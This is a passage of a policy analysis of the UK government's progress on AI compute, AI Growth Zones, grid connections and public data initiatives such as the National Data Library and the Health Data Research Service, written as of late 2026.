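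The supercomputer will be about a year late. Mark Parsons, the director of EPCC, the university centre that will run the machine, reported in its autumn newsletter that the competition to supply it had opened only at the end of July 2026 (EPCC (2026)). He expected a winner in early 2027 and a working service in the first quarter of 2028. The building is on schedule, and Narayan signed its last structural beam in September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026).

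The bigger problem is that Edinburgh's current national machine, ARCHER2, was due to close in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement opens. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder, made that decision, which Parsons called inexplicable. In the Roadmap, DSIT had presented the new machine as the way to ensure that scientists "retain" access to the most advanced simulation, and had promised to replace that machine later with no loss of service. DSIT had also said it would end cliff-edges of this kind.

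### Getting time on the machines

Applicants ask for GPU hours. A GPU hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit) running for one hour. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three main routes for applying.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU hours per project | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
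| Rapid Access | UK firms of small or medium size | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Anyone whose work fits the government's AI for science priorities | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

The first two routes, Gateway and Rapid Access, are for getting started, and neither provides money. A Gateway award is equivalent to four or five chips running continuously for three months, enough for a newcomer to test code before asking for more. In *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI explicitly welcomes first-time users. Rapid Access is for firms developing an AI product they have not yet put on the market, and UKRI now offers time on Zenith as well as Isambard-AI.

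UKRI offered 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI through the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026). That is about a sixth of what the machine's roughly 5,400 chips can supply in a year, and would cover five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum. The largest award is equivalent to running 160 chips for a year. Projects had to fit one of six priorities: engineering biology, fusion, materials, medical research, quantum technology, or AI for scientific discovery in general.

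A company that receives an Open Access award must cover part of its project's costs itself. For a small firm, the value of the computing time can be at most 70% of project costs for early research, and 45% for work closer to a product.

Clifford modelled his programme directors on those at ARIA and at DARPA, the American defence research agency, where one expert can back a project quickly on their own judgement. They play no part in this process. In the Open Access call, applicants reviewed each other's proposals. Each received up to five from a separate pool, so that marking one down wouldn't help their own chances, and anyone who missed the review deadline was disqualified. UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers and used a partial lottery to choose among the strong ones. Officials from UKRI and the business department made the final decision.

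The process is very unlike DARPA's, but it is fast. Applications closed on 17 July and the first projects could start on 24 August. Clifford wanted directors partly for their speed, and UKRI has largely achieved that speed without them. However, it can't make one big bet that most reviewers would think unwise.

In reply to R3, DSIT had promised only "mission-focused plans for allocation", and the Roadmap contains those. It also comes closer to Clifford's idea in one respect, by reserving supercomputer time for the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Each decides how to use its share, but DSIT did not publish the size of either share. The government can also pause other users' access for urgent national needs, which serves part of the purpose of the sovereign reserve Clifford wanted.

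### Partnerships abroad

The government can point to little on R6 beyond the partnerships it already had. Clifford called EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, an existing partner and asked for more work with it and for new agreements. In the Roadmap, DSIT said it would make the most of its EuroHPC membership and was "exploring" other partnerships, citing recent collaborations with Canada and France. It didn't say how much computing time British researchers would get from either country. DSIT's compute update in January 2026 didn't mention partnerships. The government had promised only to set out its approach, so it could still count R6 as met from the day the Roadmap came out.

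### Whether it is enough

The first independent evidence on the AIRR is favourable. The consultancy London Economics evaluated its early operation for the business department, and Salmon reported the results on 30 November 2026. Researchers at 43 British universities had used it for 414 projects. About two-fifths of all users said it had led to new innovations, products or services. The survey is weaker evidence than the number of projects, because users of a free service have good reason to praise it. But the evaluators also found that the AIRR had been set up with "remarkable" speed and had enough capacity during the period they studied.

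That may not last. London Economics saw signs that the machines were starting to constrain demand as the government allocated more computing time on them, particularly through the Sovereign AI Unit. Other countries are also building supercomputers quickly. In the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, Isambard-AI fell from 11th in November 2025 to 15th a year later, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

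In June 2026, two supercomputers owned by Eni, an Italian energy company, ranked sixth and eighth in the TOP500, while Cambridge's two new systems ranked 67th and 68th, according to AMD, which supplies chips for all four. The ranking understates the gap with the AI industry because it tests high-precision arithmetic and many of the largest AI clusters are not listed. Electricity capacity is a better basis for comparison with those clusters. The Edinburgh machine will have 24 megawatts. DSIT wrote in 2025 that developers in the United States, the United Arab Emirates and several European countries were building AI campuses of more than 1,000 megawatts each, over 40 times as much.

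A second consultancy, Technopolis, estimated for the business department that national facilities meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing. It put current demand at 33 to 40 billion hours a year on Nvidia's H100 chip. Isambard-AI, whose chips are of the same generation, can supply fewer than 50 million hours, or well under 1% of that. If Salmon's figures all describe the same demand, the 15% can't be a share of hours. It more likely reflects the people who answered the survey, and Technopolis acknowledged that they probably included too many users of the national machines.

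Its forecast is more encouraging for the twentyfold target. Technopolis expects demand to double every year, reaching 1.1 trillion hours by 2031, about 30 times the present level. That is slightly faster than the AIRR's planned growth, but much slower than the fourfold annual growth Clifford assumed. If Technopolis is right, an AIRR that reached 420 exaFLOPs on time would keep most of its present small share of demand.

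## AI Growth Zones and private data centres

Most of the computing power Britain uses will have to come from private data centres, as Clifford expected, and AI Growth Zones are the government's main way of getting them built. The zones offer help with electricity and planning because problems with these most often delay large data centres. Private companies build and own the data centres, and a zone can exist for years before it has a new one.

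In R4, Clifford asked the government to nominate at least one zone quickly and to work with the regions on more. He suggested starting with Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters. He also wanted ministers to consider a separate planning category for AI data centres and to make the centres eligible for financial reliefs. DSIT promised in reply to "deliver the first AI Growth Zone at Culham", if it could agree a partnership with a private company, and to set out by spring 2025 how it would choose the others. It did not promise a number of zones, an amount of computing power or an opening date.

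### From application to switch-on

The government invited expressions of interest in February 2025 and planned to announce the first winners that summer (UK government, 2025). *Government kickstarts next phase of AI Growth Zones* (Horton, 2025) reported that more than 200 responses had arrived by the end of April. Councils, mayors, data centre developers and energy firms could all apply.

The tests for formal applications were demanding. According to the UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025), its guidance for applicants, a site needed:

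- at least 500 megawatts (MW) of power by 2030
- at least 100 acres of land ready for building by 2028
- planning permission, or a credible plan to get it by 2028
- written confirmation from the local water company that it could supply enough water
- letters of support from the local authority

The power test probably ruled out more sites than any other requirement. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The UK formalises pathway for AI Growth Zones designation*, compared the 500MW threshold to the needs of about 2 million homes and expected it to narrow the field considerably. Applicants could meet it with a letter from the grid operator confirming a connection, or with a credible "behind-the-meter" supply, electricity that reaches the site without passing through the public grid.

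Ministers then designate the zones they want. A designated zone gets help from officials, priority in the queue for grid connections and, in some regions, cheaper electricity. The developer still has to obtain planning permission, a connection date, a customer for the computing power and the money to build. A customer won't commit without knowing when the power will arrive, and banks are reluctant to lend without a customer. The developer needs all four before it can finish the building, install the chips and switch them on.

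DSIT planned to launch the AI Growth Zone Delivery Unit in January 2026 to get projects through these stages. *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a UK government policy paper published that November, describes two teams within the unit. One looks for sites and investors and takes them through selection. The other gives each designated zone an account manager and a taskforce that brings together the developer, the utilities and officials. In its progress report, DSIT added that the unit would broker "offtake" (the industry's word for customers). This was useful because the entry tests had not required applicants to have a customer.

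The technology and energy secretaries set up the AI Energy Council to bring together companies from both industries and advise on how much electricity AI will need and where it might come from, including small nuclear reactors. It's hard to tell how much influence the council has had. DIGIT reported that ministers and industry discussed electricity discounts and grid access late in 2025, but the government had already announced its reforms by then. Burnham has since abolished the post held by one of the council's two chairs.

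### The wait for electricity

Developers routinely waited eight to ten years for a grid connection, particularly around London and the South East, according to City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026). A British data centre typically takes five to seven years to complete, according to UKTN's *Matt Clifford calls for ‘AI Growth Zones’ with speedy planning approval* (2025). A developer could therefore finish a building well before it had power.

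The queue of projects seeking electricity from the grid also grew very quickly, from 41 gigawatts (GW) of offers in November 2024 to 125GW by June 2025. A gigawatt is 1,000MW, roughly the output of a large power station. Some 315 data centre projects accounted for about 73GW of the total, while only about 2GW of data centres are connected today. These figures come mostly from a July 2026 consultation by Ofgem, the energy regulator, which *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) summarised for building contractors.

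Many of the 315 projects will never go ahead. Developers can apply for connections at several sites before choosing one, or apply in the hope of selling the land with a connection attached. But 40 of the projects are for 500MW or more each, enough to meet the power requirement for a growth zone, and together they total over 31GW. Five zones of the minimum size would need 2.5GW, which is a small part of the queue but would more than double the data centre capacity now connected.

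In June 2025 the UK government told applicants that its ability to speed up connections was "extremely limited" and that sites relying on such help were unlikely to be viable. Five months later, in its policy paper, it said its reforms could cut the wait by up to five years. It proposed to:

- offer zones and other strategic projects the first claim on capacity when another project leaves the queue
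- reserve capacity for them at particular points on the grid
- explore letting developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations
- give every data centre project in a zone extra engineering help through a new Connections Accelerator Service

The first two measures change who gets capacity without adding any. They help if they remove speculative projects from the queue, but otherwise they only move other projects back. Letting developers build their own lines could add capacity sooner, though in November 2025 the government was still looking for a way to allow it. Cutting five years from a wait of eight to ten would still leave three to five, so a site that joined the queue then would get power between late 2028 and late 2030.

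Officials had also started work on the grid connection queue. Ofgem and the National Energy System Operator, which runs the grid, both published papers on it on 6 November 2025, according to CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025). By July 2026 Ofgem was consulting on a fee for data centres, which would presumably discourage speculative applications. The problem remained in November 2026, when 70% of data centre operators surveyed said grid access was limiting their expansion, according to BusinessGreen's *70 per cent of data centre operators claim grid access limiting expansion* (2026). Operators have an interest in getting more grid capacity, but the queue suggests they are right.

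### A project without priority

The clearest example of the problem is outside the zones, at Loughton in Essex. Nscale, which rents out computing power for AI, planned to open what it called Britain's largest AI supercomputer there in 2027. Starmer had cited the site in connection with his AI strategy. The local network operator has since told Nscale that it can't supply the 90MW the site needs until the early 2030s, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026). The land was still being used as a scaffolding yard in March 2026.

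In October, Microsoft pulled out. Collins (2026) reported in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* that Microsoft was the only customer Nscale had publicly announced for the site. Patrizio (2026) also gave the late power supply as the reason in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*.

Loughton needed less than a fifth of the power that a growth zone is supposed to have by 2030. Its case could be an argument for zones, because the government tries to use them to direct large data centres to places where the grid has room, unlike Essex. It also shows how much projects depend on the grid, whatever ministers think of them. A zone whose connection is delayed could lose its customer in the same way.

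### Discounts and planning help

The government's electricity discount is meant to draw data centres north. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more than the grid can carry south, and the system operator then has to pay to balance supply, which adds to bills. A data centre near the wind farms can use some of that electricity. From April 2027, if Parliament passes the legislation in time, data centres in eligible zones are due to save up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. The government says other customers won't pay for the discount, because savings on balancing costs will fund it.

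A 500MW site running at full power all year would use about 4.4 million megawatt-hours. The discount would then be worth up to £105 million a year in Scotland and £61 million in the North East. The UK government put the saving at up to £80 million, which would fit a Scottish site running at about three-quarters of its capacity. The government plans to review the scheme in 2030, when the zones are supposed to reach full size, so a developer can't safely count on the discount for the life of a building.

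Its planning reforms apply mainly to England. The government promised to consult on national policy that would give growth zones "significant weight" in planning decisions, and to spend £4.5 million on experts who could help councils with data centre applications. Ministers would also be able to take over some decisions. The government would consider cutting the decision time from 18 months to 12 for the largest projects, which use a separate national process. Councils in England would have a financial incentive to approve applications because they would keep all the growth in business rates from the zones for 25 years, perhaps £5 million to £10 million a year per site.

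Scotland and Wales have their own planning systems, and the government promised only to work with the devolved administrations there. Of the five zones, only the North East gets both the discount and the English planning reforms. Culham gets the planning reforms, and Lanarkshire gets the discount. The two Welsh zones get neither, but they qualify for the help with grid connections.

### Culham, the North East and Wales

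Narayan announced Lanarkshire as the fifth zone in January 2026. He gave totals for all five zones, but gave the developer, capacity and investment figure only for Lanarkshire (UK Parliament). DSIT's progress report did not break the totals down either, so the other four zones are harder to assess.

The government chose Culham as the first AI Growth Zone in January 2025, before there were any entry tests. It planned to start with 100MW, a fifth of what later applicants had to show, and grow to 500MW. It would begin looking for a private developer that spring. Some of the computing power would be for the public sector, and the partnership was also supposed to support the Atomic Energy Authority's work on nuclear fusion. These extra conditions probably make Culham harder to deliver than an ordinary commercial site.

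The North East zone includes a site in North Tyneside linked to OpenAI. The promised investment was "potentially" £30 billion, but according to CMS, the Guardian found that £20 billion of it was "totally hypothetical", which would leave £10 billion.

The government created the North Wales zone in November 2025 and said it would bring 3,450 jobs in energy and technology (UK Parliament). The zone is near the planned site of Britain's first small modular reactors, which are nuclear power stations designed to be built largely in factories. South Wales became a zone at around the same time. Narayan told Parliament that the five zones would support 15,000 jobs. Subtracting the jobs for North Wales and Lanarkshire leaves about 8,000 for South Wales, the North East and Culham.

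City AM found that only one of these four zones had begun preparing the ground by January 2026. A site where work had not started by then would not have a finished data centre by the end of 2026, even at twice the usual British building speed.

### Lanarkshire

DataVita, a Scottish data centre company, is developing the Lanarkshire zone near Airdrie with CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out AI chips. They plan 500MW of data centres, and the government expects £8.2 billion of private investment and more than 3,400 jobs. About 800 of those are specialist AI jobs in research, engineering and running data centres, according to Wired-Gov's *Lanarkshire announced as next AI Growth Zone* (2026). The total also includes construction work, according to Peck's *DataVita’s North Lanarkshire site named AI Growth Zone*, so many of the jobs will end when construction is finished. A community fund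 is also planned. Narayan told Parliament that £540 million was "committed" to local people over 15 years, but Wired-Gov reported "up to" £543 million.

Lanarkshire has the best evidence of building of any zone. In August 2026 DataVita secured a £300 million loan package from banks and other lenders, and the National Wealth Fund, a state investor, guaranteed £202 million of it. The money will expand DataVita's existing data centre, DV1, and build a second. DataVita's managing director said that work on site was well advanced and "every megawatt is contracted", as quoted in the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). If all the capacity is contracted, DataVita has already solved the problem that Nscale now has at Loughton.

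However, the loan is less than 4% of the £8.2 billion, and the state is carrying two-thirds of the risk on it. The head of the National Wealth Fund said that private finance can be hard to find for new kinds of infrastructure on this scale. That is a fair case for a guarantee, but it also means that the "private investment" depends partly on public support. DataVita has since applied to North Lanarkshire Council for permission to build another data centre, DV4, according to Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita submits plans for third data centre at Chapelhall*. The zone is being built in stages, and some of it still needs planning permission.

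The bigger doubt is about power. The government had promised that the whole complex would be complete by 2030 and run on on-site renewables. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* reported that a Guardian investigation in July 2026 had concluded that the plans misrepresented this. According to the Morning Star, the investigation found little evidence that the developers could build the 400MW of solar and 800MW of wind they had claimed. The wind farm alone would be larger than Whitelee, the biggest onshore wind farm in the country. CMS reported that government officials and the developers had acknowledged problems with the power supply in private correspondence.

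Typical output from British solar and wind farms supports the sceptics. Solar panels produce about a tenth of their capacity on average, and onshore wind turbines a little under a third. Even if the developers built everything, they would get less than 300MW on average, and almost nothing on a still winter night. A 500MW complex would therefore need a grid connection or substantial backup power. Applicants had to show either a confirmed connection or a credible supply of their own, so it is fair to ask which Lanarkshire had when ministers chose it.

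### Opposition in Scotland

The Scottish National Party (SNP), which governs Scotland, voted in the summer of 2026 for a freeze on all new data centres. Stan (2026), in *Scotland weighs datacentre freeze that could stall UK AI*, thought this could delay the Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone. Scotland had 24 very large data centre projects at various stages, and according to the SNP motion, they would together use more than one and a half times the country's peak electricity demand.

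If that claim is even roughly right, it weakens the argument for the Scottish discount. A few large data centres could use surplus wind power and save everybody money, but 24 would use up the surplus and need new power stations or imports from England. Most of the 24 will probably never open, but people living near the sites can't know which ones will.

A vote by party members does not change planning law, and the Scottish government has not treated Lanarkshire as on hold. In August its economy secretary, Stephen Flynn, welcomed the £300 million loan and called it a milestone. But in late November, *Hyper-critical* (2026), in the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood, described a growing grassroots campaign against data centres that had looked like "a done deal". Planning is devolved, so that campaign matters more to Lanarkshire than anything the UK government can do about planning in England.

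### Reconciling the official figures

The government gave three very different investment figures on 28 and 29 January 2026. In her speech on the 28th, Kendall said it had launched four zones to create more than 10,000 jobs and "generate £100 billion of investment". The next day, DSIT's progress report attributed £28.2 billion to five zones. Lanarkshire, the new one, accounts for £8.2 billion of that, which leaves £20 billion for the other four, a fifth of Kendall's figure. An infographic that DSIT published with the report put investment at £68 billion.

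| Figure | Where it appeared | What it most likely covers |
|---|---|---|
| £100 billion | Kendall's speech | An estimate of what the whole programme could attract |
| £68 billion | DSIT's infographic | All investment pledged since January 2025, inside zones or not |
| £28.2 billion | DSIT's progress report | Investment linked to the five designated zones |
| £8.2 billion | Narayan's statement | Lanarkshire alone |

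Kendall's figure almost certainly comes from the November 2025 policy paper, which has the same two numbers. In it, the UK government estimated that its reforms would bring in "up to £100 billion of additional investment" and more than 10,000 jobs across the growth zone programme. Kendall left out "up to" and applied the estimate to the four zones that existed. The £100 billion can't be a total of actual pledges, because DSIT put all pledges since January 2025 at £68 billion, and the zones are only part of that.

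The £28.2 billion is the best of the three figures for judging the zones, but it is also a total of promised investment. It can't include the full £30 billion once mentioned for North Tyneside, because that alone is more than the total for all five zones. DSIT would have been more careful than its minister if it left out the £20 billion that the Guardian called hypothetical. The North East would then account for £10 billion, and the other £10 billion would be for Culham and Wales, which would fit the published totals exactly.

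The jobs figures are closer together. DSIT wrote in its progress report that the zones were "creating more than 15,000 jobs", while Narayan's statement on the same day said they were expected to support "up to 15,000". These conflict, because 15,000 is the minimum in one and the maximum in the other. Narayan's version is more believable because most of the data centres did not exist, so the jobs were forecasts. The 15,000 figure is consistent with Kendall's speech, in which she said the first four zones would account for more than 10,000 jobs. Subtracting Lanarkshire's 3,400 leaves about 11,600 for those four.

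Data centres are an expensive way to create jobs. Lanarkshire's figures work out at about £2.4 million of investment per job, even counting temporary jobs. Computing power is the stronger argument for the zones, but the government has not published how many megawatts the five will have in total, or when they will have them.

### Environmental and security risks

In R5, Clifford asked the government to reduce the environmental and security risks of AI infrastructure, work with the intelligence agencies, and back British companies with more efficient or more secure hardware. DSIT promised only to "set out" in its compute strategy how it would address the risks, so it could again keep its promise by publishing a document.

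As evidence on sustainability, DSIT said in the progress report that it was choosing locations close to sources of renewable energy. Its two examples were the small modular reactors planned for North Wales and a micro-grid (a small local power network) in Lanarkshire. Nuclear power is low-carbon but not renewable, and nobody has built the reactors yet. The Guardian criticised the Lanarkshire power plan in detail six months later. Neither project had reduced any emissions by January 2026.

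The entry tests for zones only partly address environmental harm. Applicants must prove that they have enough water and explain what they will do with their wastewater, which is a real safeguard. Low-carbon electricity counts in a site's favour but is not required, so a zone could qualify with a gas-fired power station. That is a realistic possibility, because about 100 British data centre projects plan to build their own gas plants, according to InternetUA. Long waits for grid connections make gas more attractive and so make the environmental problem worse.

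DSIT, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre have set up a research programme on secure computing systems for AI. This is closer to what Clifford wanted, though the research will take time to affect the data centres that companies are designing now. The government also missed an easy opportunity by leaving security out of the published entry tests for growth zones.

### How R4 can count as met

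techUK named the designation of growth zones as one of the areas where the dashboard showed most progress, so R4 is very likely among the 38. On the number of zones the government did well. Clifford had asked for at least one quickly, and it designated five in a year. It also set out a selection process by spring 2025, as promised, and went some way towards his idea of financial relief with the electricity discounts. Its policy paper did not take up the separate planning category.

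The government kept its promise to deliver Culham in 2025 if "deliver" means giving an area the status of a zone and the help that goes with it. Clifford's wording supports this reading, because he asked the government to "establish" zones that would "facilitate" building, and establishing a zone comes before building any data centre there. But DSIT used the word differently in January 2026, when it listed "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among its remaining tasks. By that definition, it had not delivered Culham or any other zone, and half of its commitment on R4 was unmet.

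DataVita's DV1 is a working data centre inside a growth zone, but it predates the zone. A fairer measure of R4 would be how much new capacity the zones have connected to a power supply. The government already set a standard for this in its entry tests, which require each site to have 500MW by 2030.

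## Opening up public and private data

Clifford made seven recommendations on data, and the government says it has met six of them. He wanted the government to choose at least five valuable public datasets to open to AI developers (R7), decide what new data to collect (R8), publish guidelines for releasing datasets (R9) and give researchers valuable data together with computing time (R10). He also wanted it to pay for new datasets (R11), reward people who open up private ones (R12) and create a collection of British media that AI companies could license (R13). By December 2026 the government had published the guidelines and tidied up its open data website, but most of the new data was still to come.

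### What makes data useful to AI

Clifford wrote in the Action Plan that data is particularly valuable if it is missing from the training sets of current models and "encodes new insights about the world". AI companies train their models largely on much the same text and images from the open web, so adding more of this material helps little. Hospital scans matched with what later happened to the patients could teach a model something new, and the government holds a lot of this kind of data because it runs the services that produce it.

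Most of that data is hard to use as it stands. About 80% of patient data is not in a standard format, according to the House of Lords Library (2026), because doctors record it as a mixture of notes, letters, test results and images. Making a dataset "AI-ready" involves four kinds of work:

- **Format:** software must be able to read the data. A scanned court judgment is fine for a lawyer, but a developer needs the text, with the court, date and cited laws marked in the same way every time.
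- **Documentation:** developers need to know what each field means, who collected the data and how.
- **Access rules:** open data needs a clear licence, and sensitive data needs a procedure for deciding who may see it.
- **Privacy:** officials can remove names, keep the data on a secure system, or release "synthetic" data, which consists of invented records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones.

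The Open Data Institute (ODI), a data policy non-profit, recommends a documentation format called Croissant, which lets machine-learning software read a dataset's description directly. Before the Action Plan came out, the ODI found that chatbots often gave wrong answers about public services even though their makers had scraped government websites, and it blamed the way government published its data. Models have improved greatly since then, but they still need a reliable source for facts that change, such as benefit rates.

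### The National Data Library

Labour promised a National Data Library (NDL) in its 2024 manifesto without making clear what it would be. The government later gave it over £100 million. DSIT's *National Data Library* (2026), an update published three days before the dashboard, announced a survey, five "kickstarter" projects and the guidelines for R9.

The survey asked businesses and researchers which public data would help them, including data that nobody yet collects. DSIT called it the first in a series of open calls, which Clifford had asked for in R8. But the survey is only a first step, because he also wanted the answers to shape what data the state collects.

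The kickstarters are the government's evidence for R7.

| Project | Data | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| Energy bill support | Household earnings, benefits and energy use | Public bodies looking for households in need |
| Long-term health conditions and work | Records from several public services | The services themselves |
| Adult social care | Local care services and demand | Care providers, councils and researchers |
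| Legal guidance | Legal data from the National Archives | Developers of AI tools for small firms |
| Weather and climate | Met Office data | Businesses, councils and communities |

Lloyd told the Lords that these projects were "making high-impact datasets available to AI researchers and innovators". At most three of them fit that description. The first two would link personal data within government, which could do a lot of good but would give outside developers nothing. DSIT also wrote only that the projects would "explore" or "test" what was possible. Under R7, the government only had to identify datasets it would "seek to make available", so three of the projects arguably qualify, but Clifford asked for at least five.

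In June 2026 the government relaunched data.gov.uk, its open data website since 2010, as the National Data Library. Ian Murray, then the digital minister, told O'Malley in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is* that the library was "essentially the top skin for what we've already got". He admitted that the old site was "a bit of a mess" and said the first job was to repair it. New datasets and data that businesses could pay for would come later, but he had no rule yet for deciding what should be free.

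*The National Data Library roadmap* (Government Digital Service, 2026), published in October, reports that the service's staff had removed over 60,000 broken links from the site and made more than 70 pages that gather popular datasets by theme and explain who publishes them. This makes the site much more useful to people looking for, say, transport data. It does much less for Clifford's main purpose, because the pages cover some of the country's most widely used public datasets, which AI companies are likely to have already.

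O'Malley's main criticism was that the library's team has no power to make other departments publish anything. Murray replied that the approach was "more carrot than stick" and that departments would cooperate because better data would save them money. That seems optimistic, because a department pays to clean up its data while most of the benefit goes to others, and many departments had left their links on the old site broken for years. The roadmap explicitly rules out mandating publication or standards. It also lists finding out "what data is in demand" as a long-term aim, nine months after the survey that was meant to begin that work.

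### The Open Data Institute's criticisms

The Open Data Institute (ODI) welcomed the Action Plan on the day it came out but listed several gaps, two of which the government has dealt with. The ODI said the plan was vague about funding, and the National Data Library (NDL) now has a budget. It also said the plan ignored the data bill then going through Parliament, which has since become law as the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

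The government has partly dealt with a third concern, the lack of public involvement. DSIT set up an advisory group of independent experts and commissioned ten focus groups and ten interviews, which began within a month of the ODI's response. In Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026), participants strongly wanted to know who could access which data and why. Focus groups and interviews are a reasonable way to find out what worries people, but they don't give the public continuing oversight.

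The other gaps remain. The ODI wanted formal standards for data quality and for recording where data came from, but the government has issued guidelines that departments don't have to follow. It wanted a ten-year plan for the country's data infrastructure, but the October roadmap is mostly a work plan for a website. It also asked for support for start-ups that specialise in preparing data, which DSIT's January update did not offer.

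### What researchers can use now

In late 2026, outside researchers can access a good deal of British public data, but nearly all of it comes from schemes older than the Action Plan.

| Data | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open government data | Anyone can use it, through the NDL website |
| NHS hospital, prescription and death records | Approved researchers can apply |
| UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England | Approved researchers can apply, and GP records are being added |
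| School curriculum materials | Education technology firms can use them, through a store launched in September 2024 |
| The five kickstarters | Announced as exploratory projects, and absent from the October roadmap |
| Health Data Research Service | Under construction |
| Creative Content Exchange | In a pilot when last reported, in January 2026 |

The government sometimes counted loosely, as it did with the curriculum store. In the progress report, DSIT listed the store's development among its work of the past year, but in an update three days earlier it had dated the launch to four months before the Action Plan.

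The GP records are the most important addition. UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 volunteers who agreed to its use in research, but researchers lacked their GP records. In February 2026 the government agreed to provide them in coded form, with NHS England taking legal responsibility, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026). Digital Health expected this to double the recorded cases of conditions that GPs usually handle, such as arthritis and dementia. A later legal direction also covers volunteers in Our Future Health and Genomics England, according to HDR UK's *Linking GP data for consenting research participants is gamechanger* (2026).

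### The Health Data Research Service

The largest data project linked to the plan is the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), a government-owned company funded with up to £500 million from the government and £100 million from Wellcome, a medical research charity. The government announced it in April 2025, after an independent review called for a national service to make health data easier to use.

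Researchers' main complaint is delay. NHS England runs one secure database and there are ten regional ones, each with its own access process. Since April 2026 researchers have been able to register once for all the regional databases, according to the NHS Research SDE Network, but they must still apply for the data separately. Melanie Ivarsson, the chief executive of HDRS, told peers that some researchers had taken full maternity leave for one child, or even two, and come back to find their data still wasn't ready. She wants to cut waits from months or years to weeks.

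She and the chair, Baroness Blackwood, explained their plans in June in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026). They want to start by linking GP records to hospital, prescribing and death records, so that researchers could follow a patient from the first symptoms reported to a GP through treatment to the outcome. They would then add scans, laboratory results and genetic data, and perhaps later pollution or education data.

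HDRS plans to leave most of the data where it is and connect the existing databases behind a "single front door", rather than copy everything into one giant database. Blackwood said the public was understandably uncomfortable with the idea of a giant database and that newer technology had made it unnecessary. A researcher would apply through HDRS, get approval for a particular project, and use a secure computer system to analyse records with the patients' identities removed. Staff would check the results before the researcher could take them out.

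Ivarsson said AI developers, too, could train models on health data only inside these systems, with every action open to audit. She hadn't settled how to audit the training, and HDRS had only nine people at the time.

The launch date of the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) depends on whether it refers to the organisation, the first parts of the service or the full service. BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026) reported a July launch, but that can only mean the organisation. In September the House of Lords Library still expected the first parts of the service by the end of the year, as NHS England's *Health Data Research Service* had promised. DSIT's date for the full service is December 2030.

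On 6 December, HDRS announced £7.2 million for 11 research projects (*Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments*, 2026). One links 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records, and another compares children's treatment across 14 hospitals. HDRS is also supporting 43 projects to improve the technology behind health data. The government could reasonably say that delivery had begun on time, but HDRS described the service itself as still "being built". The grants go to particular teams, and other researchers still have to use the old routes.

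### Consent and trust

Researchers can use patients' records unless the patients opt out, and 5.69% had opted out by July 2026, more than three million people in England. Lord Patel, a member of the committee, objected that most patients would be included without knowing they had a choice. Blackwood replied that this was already the position and that worried patients could talk to their GP. That is true, but it doesn't help people who have never heard of the scheme. Ivarsson gave a better answer, saying she wanted people to understand what they were opting out of and wasn't sure they currently did.

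The case for including people by default is that asking everyone for consent would be slow and would distort the data. Baroness Willis, another committee member, pointed out that some groups are less likely to consent. A model trained without their data could work less well for them.

The privacy campaign medConfidential accepts the opt-out system but wants the NHS to apply it strictly. Its *HDRS could be good* (2026) calls on HDRS not to process any data on patients who have opted out of research. Its later *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers are working around patients' choices, and that patients should be able to see in the NHS App every project that uses their data. Both demands seem reasonable. The opt-out rate is below 6%, so HDRS would lose little data by agreeing to the first, and the second would provide the transparency that Blackwood says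 she wants.

medConfidential's objection to AI is harder to answer. It says the NHS paused an AI project that had used patient records because the project broke the rules, and that a large model may contain patient data in a form no one can check. It wants researchers to build and test such models inside the secure system and take out only what they learn. But hospitals may need the model itself. Blackwood gave the example of PRRDetect, an algorithm developed with Genomics England and already used to identify tumours and the mutations doctors could target. Experts can probably check a small algorithm like that well enough. HDRS needs a rule on whether a large model can ever leave the secure system, because a promise to review "outputs" doesn't settle that.

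The public's caution is understandable. The NHS suspended two earlier schemes to collect GP records, care.data and its 2021 successor, after public opposition. In April 2026, UK Biobank data that approved researchers had downloaded appeared for sale online. UK Biobank suspended access to its research platform and withdrew permission from the institutions involved, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank* (2026). The case supports HDRS's plan to stop data leaving its systems, because vetting researchers had not been enough to protect the data.

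Funding is another difficulty, because HDRS is supposed to become self-sustaining and so will have to charge. Drug and technology companies are the most likely to pay well, but NHS England's 2024 research found that the public trusted them least with patient data. Ivarsson replied that the pharmaceutical industry develops over 90% of drugs, and that people largely accept commercial use if it serves the public and the health system gets some of the value. HDRS had not decided what to charge or how to share that value.

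GPs also have a say because each practice legally controls its own patients' records. Some witnesses suggested to the committee that HDRS should take over that control, which would free about 6,000 practices from the legal risk. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026), written by a trainee GP in October, describes the proposed changes to NHS data as a shift of control from clinicians to politicians. In the UK Biobank arrangement, NHS England took on the liability, which suggests a possible solution, but those patients had all volunteered.

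### British media for AI training

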